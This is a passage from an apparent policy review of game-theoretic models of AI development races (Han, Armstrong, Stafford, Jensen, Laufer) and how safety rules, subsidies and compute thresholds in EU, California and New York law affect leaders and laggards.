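Han and colleagues compared these sanctions with rewards. A rewarding developer takes precautions and speeds up any rival that does the same, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, again at some cost to its own speed. It has the advantage over unsafe developers when

p > 1 − (1 + gain − cost) ÷ (3s)

where the gain is the speed that the other safe developer receives. If the gain is 3 and the cost 1.5, the line falls from 0.78 to 0.44. A reward that costs as much as it gives has no effect, whereas a punishment with equal cut and cost can still help.

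Developers that reward others remain rare because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. Rewarders still help safe development return. Unsafe developers displace safe ones, rewarders displace unsafe ones, and safe developers that give no rewards then displace the rewarders, restarting the cycle.

In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards were expensive but gave the recipient much more than they cost. Rewards never caused over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions once the risk is clearly high. The case for rewards is weaker if a disaster would harm the public, since much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would then be justified.

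A reward for precautions helps a safe developer whether it is ahead or behind, while a sanction helps it only if it has an unsafe rival.

### Commitments that developers can refuse

A regulator that wants to avoid over-regulation would have to know p and s, and early in a technology's life it usually knows neither. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed a way to do without them. Before a race, two developers can agree to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and only a developer that breaks it faces punishment. There are five strategies:

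- commit, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it;
- commit and keep the agreement, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and then break the agreement;
- refuse to commit and develop unsafely;
- refuse to commit but take precautions anyway.

The first two strategies develop unsafely if the other side refuses. In the simulations, β was 1 and the other values matched those in the main example. Punishment reduced the offender's speed by 1 and the punisher's by either 0.3 or 1.

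At low risk, developers that openly refused to commit became the most common. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that kept and enforced agreements became the most common. At higher risks, most developers took precautions without any agreement. Each outcome maximised the developers' average earnings. When punishment was expensive, some developers made commitments and broke them.

The system works because a developer that refuses an agreement risks its rival developing unsafely too. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 61 if its rival takes precautions regardless. If its rival responds to the refusal by also developing unsafely, it earns 30.8, less than the 51 it would earn by agreeing. At a risk of 0.1, two developers that refuse earn 69.3 each, so agreeing is not worthwhile. Developers therefore agree only where precautions increase their joint earnings, and the regulator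 does not have to measure the risk.

Han and colleagues found much the same when an outside institution punished developers. Sanctioning every unsafe developer led to over-regulation when risk was low, while sanctioning only those who broke agreements did not. Lowering the speed penalty from 1 to 0.5 made over-regulation milder but left more unsafe development in the dilemma zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three policies, and sanctions limited to broken commitments perform best.

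Han's 2023 essay concludes that companies should be able to opt out of safety agreements without repercussions, but the model only partly supports this. No institution punishes a company for opting out, but the company loses the advantage of racing against a careful rival. If that rival would have stayed careful anyway, opting out would be as profitable as unsafe development was before. The public also has no say in the agreement. If the harm to the public from a disaster were nine times the developer's share of the prize, society would prefer precautions at any risk above 0.033, but two developers would both opt out at any risk up to about 0.33.

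Anthropic's original safety policy, by contrast, was a unilateral commitment, so it put no pressure on rivals to accept the same terms. Enforcement also differs between the model and practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government and concluded that such promises need clear definitions and public verification.

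### Developers with unequal numbers of rivals

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. Simulations from 2022 instead placed developers on networks, where each competed with and copied only its neighbours. Some networks were regular grids in which every developer had four neighbours. In others, a few developers, called hubs, had many neighbours and most had a few. These uneven networks had 1,000 developers with an average of four connections, and β was 1.

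The grids gave almost the same results as the basic model. On the uneven networks, safe development survived over a much wider range of risk in the short race, so less of the dilemma zone needed regulation. The effect was strongest where a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other. In the long race, uneven networks encouraged risk-taking, sometimes even where precautions would have been better.

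The simulations also forced some developers to take precautions, starting with the best-connected ones, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, forcing a few hubs to be safe moved much of the population towards safety. In the innovation zone, unsafe development declined more gradually. In the long race, forcing the largest hub to be safe was usually enough to make all 1,000 developers safe, even where this reduced their earnings.

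This is only weak support for asymmetric rules that cover just the biggest companies, because a hub is a developer with many competitors, not necessarily the one with the most capable technology. A hub is influential because its earnings are added up across all its races, so smaller neighbours see a rich developer and copy its conduct. When the simulations divided earnings by the number of rivals, the benefit of an uneven network nearly vanished. A start-up won't gain a large company's markets by copying its precautions, and a start-up that understands this has less reason to follow.

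### A leader that got ahead by skipping precautions

Every developer in the basic model starts from the same point, and without sanctions only an unsafe developer can pull ahead. After ten rounds against a safe rival, the unsafe developer has completed 15 steps and the rival 10. In a race between the two types, a sanction on unsafe conduct therefore always falls on the leader and adds no burden for the safe laggard, like Cedar in the earlier example.

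The model assumes that the leader bears the larger burden, so it cannot be evidence for that part of the claim that safety rules punish leaders. It does show that burdening the leader can be the right policy. At a risk of 0.6, the leader is ahead because it took a gamble that leaves developers worse off when all of them take it.

Even here, a sanction does not always shorten the lead. If punishment takes 0.5 from both speeds, the unsafe developer is still five steps ahead after ten rounds. Its rival now needs ten rounds to cover that distance instead of five, so the lead in time has doubled. To help the laggard catch up, the sanction must slow the leader more than the laggard, by enough to cancel the leader's original speed advantage.

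Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections concerns a careless laggard chasing a careful leader, a situation the basic model cannot represent. A company might be ahead because it has better researchers or more computing power, while a rival skips tests to catch up. The same sanction on unsafe conduct would then penalize the laggard and protect the leader. A rule against skipping precautions can therefore hurt or help the leader, depending on how the leader got ahead.

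### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when they are ahead or behind. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Pairs played the race with the round payoffs shown earlier and a speed advantage of 1.5 for unsafe moves. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, for an average of nine rounds.

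The player who had made the most progress won 100 units of experimental currency. The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept its round payoffs. At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose safe moves could expect about 59 units each over nine rounds, while a player who always chose unsafe moves against a safe opponent could expect about 12.

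Many participants chose unsafe moves even then. In their planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% treatments, and people's general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices. The results on race position come from exploratory analyses they added afterwards, which makes those results more likely to be due to chance.

The opponent's last move best predicted whether a participant would play unsafe. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. When both had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This second result is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each participant's first move.

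It also does not apply to every leader. For participants who had just gained ground by making an unsafe move while their opponent played safe, the estimates imply that a larger lead slightly increased the odds of another unsafe move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same data that winners chose unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers.

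If the exploratory findings hold, a rule that makes a careful developer fall behind could also make it less careful, and one developer's violation could lead its rivals to do the same. A short game with small payments is only a rough guide to how a company would respond. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company may have to consider harm to the public.

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the race, with up to five players. In the larger races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When prompted to represent a risk-seeking executive, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the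 time.

### Assumptions that affect the result

The basic model gives the runner-up nothing from the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of work in this field, criticises existing models for concentrating on such winner-takes-all races. If the runner-up instead received 30% of the prize, the risk above which safe development tends to spread would fall from 0.78 to about 0.47. A rule that shared the gains could therefore encourage precautions without punishing anyone, although the telecom evidence suggests it might also reduce investment.

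The speed advantage of 1.5 may be much too high for some precautions. Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of proposed American safety rules at about 2% of training costs. If that made a developer 2% slower, s would be 1.02. Safe development would then be better for the developers at any risk above 0.02, but it would not tend to spread until the risk reached 0.67. There is little argument against requiring precautions this cheap, but developers would still be tempted to skip them when a tiny lead wins everything.

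Strategies can also spread by copying only if there are many developers, many races and results that others can see. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and they may not get a second race after a disaster. They can look ahead instead of waiting to see which strategy earns more. They may also misjudge the risk, whereas the payoffs in the model always reflect the true risk.

Other models relax some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies firms that share the risk of a common disaster and can respond to each other during the race. *Both eyes open* (2023) and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treat regulators as players with their own incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one side a capability advantage from the start, so it can be used to study a leader that did not get ahead by skipping precautions.

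## Models in which one developer starts ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which some teams are better at building AI than others before any of them decides how careful to be. A team can therefore be ahead because of its skill and can use its lead to take more precautions.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

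A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the degree to which the team minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How the leader chooses its safety level

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The gap is the leader's capability minus the closest laggard's. It measures the lead in safety precautions rather than time, so with a gap of 0.3, the leader can be 0.3 safer than that laggard and still tie with it.

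To win, the laggard has to set its safety level just below s − gap, where s is the leader's level. Its expected payoff is then about s − gap. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). The laggard therefore holds back as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − gap, or s ≤ gap ÷ e

The leader loses the prize if its own AI causes a disaster, so it takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race. Its safety level is the gap divided by enmity, or 1 if the gap is larger than enmity.

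With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while the leader's victory would be worth 0.28 to it. A rule that halves the gap to 0.15 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

This is the formal argument against rules that shrink a lead. It does not apply when the lead is very large, because a leader with a gap of 0.9 would still choose complete safety if a rule cut the gap by 0.3. Lower enmity can also make up for a smaller gap. If the rule halved the gap but a treaty halved enmity to 0.3, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5.

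The result also requires the leader to use its whole lead for safety. In the model, the leader has no other use for its lead, since winning by a wide margin earns no more than winning narrowly. A real company can also use a lead to release products earlier or win customers, and taking away a lead that it would have used that way would reduce safety only slightly.

### Adding a minimum safety level

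The rule considered so far changes the gap between teams but lets each team choose its own precautions. Most safety rules also require some precautions directly. Armstrong and colleagues' game has no regulator, but a minimum safety level is easy to add.

If the minimum applies to everyone, the laggard cannot legally go below it, so the leader can exceed it by the whole gap and still win. The leader's safety level becomes the larger of gap ÷ e and minimum + gap, capped at 1. The table keeps enmity (e) at 0.6.

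| Rule | Gap | Winner | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Leader | 0.5 |
| Halves the gap, sets no minimum | 0.15 | Leader | 0.25 |
| Halves the gap, minimum of 0.35 for everyone | 0.15 | Leader | 0.5 |
| Minimum of 0.6 for everyone | 0.3 | Leader | 0.9 |
| Minimum of 0.6 for the leader only | 0.3 | Laggard | just under 0.3 |

A modest minimum can thus cancel the harm from a smaller lead. A minimum of 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% if it applies to both teams, but if it applies only to the leader, the laggard overtakes and the risk rises to about 70%. Under a leader-only minimum, the winning laggard is more careful than the leader was without any rule only if the minimum exceeds 0.8.

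Anthropic's warning about a developer that pauses alone describes much the same situation. A rule that the laggard can ignore has the same effect as a unilateral pause.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Information about capabilities changes the risk even when the capabilities stay the same. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

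A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has no reason to think the race is close, and when capabilities vary widely, cutting corners on safety rarely changes who wins. If both capabilities are public and the teams turn out to be close, both have a strong incentive to cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) view openness more favourably in a later model, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, because rivals may also learn that they are far apart and then compete less. They find public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A law that makes developers publish their capabilities could therefore reduce or increase the pressure to cut corners, depending on how close the developers turn out to be.

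More teams can raise the risk because a larger field usually has a closer runner-up. With public information, an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities between 0 and 0.6, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If regulation protects leaders by keeping newcomers out, as its critics say, that would improve safety in this model, which doesn't include what customers lose from weaker competition. However, more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then likely to be a highly capable team with little need to take risks.

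### A laggard with an outside chance

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard can win only if a rule holds the leader back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new military technology and gives the laggard a chance of winning from behind.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. It can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a high risk of a disaster that hurts both sides, and a version one level lower carries a lower risk. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

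A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows why distance and enmity both matter. Suppose the laggard will lose if it waits. If it uses its best technology now, it has an 18% chance of winning and a 12% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 70% of cases nothing happens, and it loses later. Trying is better than waiting if

−0.12 − 0.7e > −e, or e > 0.4

A laggard therefore gambles if it is hostile enough and otherwise waits. A laggard so far behind that it had only a 1% chance of winning would gamble only if its enmity were above 0.92.

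A laggard that catches up understands its old technology better and can use it with a risk of, say, 1% instead of 12%. It also has less reason to hurry, since it may be first to master the technology. A smaller gap can therefore reduce the risk when the laggard is hostile, but it increases the risk when the laggard is less hostile, because a state that had stayed out of the race now finds it worthwhile to take part.

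Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. They expect that Russia might take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Britain would not. A laggard's gamble can also make the leader, who may try to win before the laggard causes a disaster, less careful.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is dangerous because the slightest cut in safety guarantees a win. Equally capable teams therefore undercut each other until no precautions remain. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that is level with its rival can hold back for a period and still win. A rule that shrinks a lead does the most harm when a small advantage decides the race and a cautious developer has no later chance to win.

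The effect of a rule also depends on how far it shrinks the lead. A rule that brings a hopeless laggard within reach of the leader may lead it to take more risks, while one that brings a risk-taking laggard level with the leader may make it more cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They think it may be better to reduce enmity between the two sides, or to discourage both from using the technology.

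*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The leader has a reason to offer this only if its lead in capability is large enough. A rule that shrinks the lead could therefore remove that reason.

The findings on close and unequal races also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. But progress in the model has a fixed average speed, so a laggard cannot catch up by working harder. Stafford and colleagues also assume that where several outcomes are possible, the states settle on the least dangerous one.

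### Safer technology can mean more disasters

A safety rule may require research that makes a technology less likely to fail. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such research can increase total risk, because states start using a technology that had been too dangerous. This response is called risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader has reached the second level of knowledge, and the laggard has reached the first. Each has a 25% chance of moving up a level after each period. The overall risks in the table follow from these values.

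| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version with a 5% risk | about 4% |
| 16% | Use their most powerful version immediately | about 17% |
| 5% | Use their most powerful version immediately | about 5% |

Cutting the risk of each use from 21% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even a cut to 5% leaves the states slightly worse off than they were at 21%, when caution kept them from using the technology.

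States that are more hostile would use their most powerful technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to help them. Stafford and colleagues advise scientists to consider holding back small safety improvements to powerful weapons until they can offer a large one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while serious risks remain.

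A rule can avoid risk compensation by restricting use directly. If both states had to wait until they mastered the technology, the risk in the example would fall to zero, and the leader would still win about 79% of the time. Each state would need to trust the other to obey, which is difficult for rivals.

### Cheaper computing power for the leader or the laggard

In both of these models, luck determines each developer's capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead lets developers buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. We can therefore use the model to study what happens when a policy changes one developer's costs.

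The model has two equations for each developer:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means a 20% chance of disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety from 4 to 2, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 33%. If θ is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

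A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a small advantage raises its chance only slightly. The winner receives a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone.

Jensen and colleagues first changed the price of compute for two identical developers, much as a symmetric rule might raise costs for everyone. Higher prices improve safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. If α and β are both 0.5, that threshold is 1. When θ is 1.5, doubling all spending reduces the odds of avoiding disaster by 16%, so making compute more expensive improves safety. When θ is 0.5, doubling all spending raises those odds by 19%, so higher prices reduce safety.

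They then gave one developer twice the other's B, so it got twice the performance from the same compute. This developer is the leader, although its advantage is efficiency rather than an earlier start. A subsidy halved the price of compute for whichever developer received it.

When θ is fairly high, subsidising the leader improves safety more than subsidising the laggard. With the subsidy, the leader can put more compute into safety and still stay ahead. Giving the same subsidy to the laggard narrows the gap and leaves both developers under pressure to perform.

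The advantage of helping the leader has limits:

- If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to subsidise the laggard. Both developers already invest in safety, and helping the leader would push the laggard to cut corners.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is better whenever θ is above −1.
- If θ is very high, it is best to subsidise nobody, because cheaper compute makes powerful systems more dangerous whoever gets it.

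A very large subsidy to a single developer, whether leader or laggard, can bring the risk close to zero, because its rival can hardly compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may intensify the race and raise the risk. Jensen and colleagues note that the result for very large subsidies would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake, for example because they wanted advanced AI sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* has the same weakness, because its leader can use its lead only to improve safety.

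A small extra cost should have roughly the opposite effect of a small subsidy, so a rule that burdens only the leader would reduce safety where subsidising the leader improves it. Where θ is so high that any subsidy does harm, burdening the leader could improve safety, though burdening the laggard should improve it more.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in every case they tried, but they did not prove these claims mathematically. They did not estimate θ for real AI systems, so the model does not show which of these situations applies today.

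### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether subsidising the more careful developer, such as Cedar in the earlier example, improves safety. In one version of their model, the two developers differ only in how difficult they think safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other. If their beliefs are fairly similar, subsidising the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely.

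In another version, the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. For many parameter values, subsidising its less careful rival then works better. A subsidy to the careful developer makes the rival cut back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure, and the careful developer gives up relatively little safety in response.

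This result weakens the argument that protecting a careful leader always makes a race safer, because the effect on competitors' behavior can outweigh the effect on the leader's. It applies to developers that value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that valued safety for its own sake would behave differently.

### When one firm builds on another's model

A rule can also shift safety work between firms that cooperate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts that model, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. A version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

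The general-purpose developer moves first and chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own improvements, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety, for either firm or both.

The mechanism is easiest to see when the firms choose only safety. Suppose the finished product earns revenue equal to its safety level, and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. The other rows follow from the formulas of Laufer and colleagues.

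| Safety floor | Safety from the general-purpose developer | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

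A floor of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. The floor guarantees that the specialist will reach 0.4, so the general-purpose developer can stop investing in safety, save its costs and still collect half the revenue. The specialist adds 0.4 instead of 0.25, but this increase is smaller than the amount the developer withdraws.

Any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this example. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. At 0.5 or above, the law requires at least as much safety as the firms would have provided without it. If the floor exceeds 2, the firms cannot both cover their costs, so they abandon the product.

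Laufer and colleagues model both performance and safety. They prove that some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires whenever each firm profits from investing in both and the costs follow a similar quadratic form. Letting the firms negotiate how to split the revenue does not prevent this.

A floor on the general-purpose developer alone never backfires in the model. Suitable floors on both firms can leave both better off, as in the last row of the table. Each firm wants the other to invest more but cannot rely on a promise to do so, and floors make the investment a legal requirement. But the developer's floor has to be high enough, because a rule that falls mainly on the specialist can still backfire even if it covers both firms.

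In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares a weak rule for specialists to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but exempts large suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

The two firms in this model are partners, not a leader and a laggard. The general-purpose developer can do less on safety only because the specialist adds precautions to a product they both profit from. A leader gains nothing comparable when a rival makes a separate product safer. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a weak rule for laggards to make a leader less careful.

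The problem could arise between competitors if one builds on the other's work. A laggard might adapt a model whose weights the leader has published, and pay to use it. If the law required safeguards only in the laggard's finished product, the leader might leave more of the safety work to the laggard. Competition between several developers or several specialists could change this result, but Laufer and colleagues leave that question for future research.

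The profits also help explain why a large AI company might favour regulating applications rather than models. In the example, the general-purpose developer earns the most when the law sets a strong safety floor for the specialist alone. The specialist then has to do most of the safety work and keeps no profit. A company could therefore gain at its partner's expense by supporting a rule that makes products safer.

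### Why the models give different answers

The models disagree about shrinking a lead mainly because they differ in how a developer wins and what it can do with an advantage.

| Model | Effect of a smaller lead or a burden on one firm | Assumption that drives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes fewer precautions, unless its lead is still very large or a minimum covers everyone | The slightest advantage wins, and the leader spends its whole lead on safety |
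| Stafford and colleagues | Catching up makes a hostile laggard with an outside chance safer, but draws a less hostile one into the race | A developer that is level can wait and still win |
| Jensen and colleagues | Favouring the laggard over the leader usually reduces safety if more powerful systems are much harder to make safe | Developers divide compute between performance and safety, and a small advantage brings only a slightly better chance of winning |
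| Laufer and colleagues | A weak floor for the specialist alone reduces safety | Both firms' precautions go into the same product |

The three race models and the earlier model of safe and unsafe developers all have a single prize. Where second place also brings a reward, a smaller lead should matter less than these models suggest. They also leave out technological spillovers from the leader to the laggard, which models of diffusion include.

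For someone designing a rule, coverage matters more than the exact size of the lead, as the minimum of 0.6 in the first model showed. Much of the formal argument against shrinking a lead therefore applies to rules that laggards can escape.

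## Training-compute thresholds and whom they cover

In the race model, a less careful laggard won when only the leader had to meet a minimum safety level. The main laws on frontier AI also cover only some developers, whom they select mostly by training compute. The two thresholds in use are 10^25 FLOP and ten times that, 10^26 FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

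### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Compute line | Other test | Legal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can also select a smaller model for its capabilities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | None for general-purpose models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
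| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a model enters this class if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Caputo expects this threshold to matter more than a presumption normally would, because the Commission has too few staff to evaluate every model.

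These duties have applied since August 2025. An amendment in 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover even models a company never releases.

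A company can also come under the Act by modifying someone else's model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP, far more than most adaptations need.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025, but state laws still use the threshold. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same compute threshold and revenue test as SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning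 as well as for the original training run.

In the amended text from the New York State Senate, a developer's duties depend on both tests:

| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^26 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and help pay for the regulator |

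The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. Alder, the small firm with the most capable model in the earlier example, might therefore have only the light duties, while Birch, a much larger laggard, would have the full set if its model also crossed the compute threshold. The law would then burden the laggard more than the leader.

An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute cost more than $100 million, but it also covered models distilled from such a model. The distillation clause would have applied to a laggard that trained a model on the leader's outputs, even if the laggard used little compute itself. The amended definition drops both the cost test and the distillation clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the revenue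 test also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer.

Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the amended Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Excluding them avoids the problem Laufer and colleagues found with weak safety floors for specialists.

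Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, with some additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026). But Congress may override all three states' laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

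### Fixed, rising and relative lines

A fixed threshold stays at the same number until someone changes the law. A rising threshold increases over time, either on a schedule or when a regulator decides to raise it. A relative threshold moves with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far.

To compare them, suppose the leader uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for this year's model and quadruples that amount each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites similar historical growth of four to five times a year. Also suppose that the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that a laggard matches each of the leader's models one year later. The table gives all amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

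| | This year | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's training run | 30 | 120 | 480 | 1,920 |
| Laggard's training run | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Fixed line | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Line that doubles every year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 12 | 48 | 192 |
| Compute needed to match the leader's model of this year | 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

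The leader is above every threshold in every year. The laggard reaches the fixed threshold after one year and is well above it after two. If the threshold doubles every year, the laggard crosses it only in the third year. The laggard never reaches the relative threshold because it always uses a twelfth of the leader's compute.

The last row tracks a fixed capability instead of a company. Matching the leader's present model takes 10^26 FLOP after one year, which is the threshold for the American duties, and a third of that after two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more companies over time, but it stops covering models with the capability that lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

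A fixed compute threshold burdens mainly the leader at first, but the difference shrinks as laggards cross it too. A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the burden on the companies at the front, and each new record by the leader can exempt a laggard that has done nothing to change its own risk. It also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

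The laws in force set fixed compute thresholds but differ in how those thresholds can be changed. The EU can raise or lower its threshold, as Kumar and Manning note, and Caputo adds that the Commission must keep the criteria up to date. New York's threshold is written into the RAISE Act, so changing it would take a new law, though the office in charge of the act will recommend any changes in a yearly report starting in 2028. Belfield describes compute thresholds as meant to rise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier systems.

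### How many models will cross a fixed line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each line if it stayed where it is.

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They also forecast the effect of a relative threshold, which would cover models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

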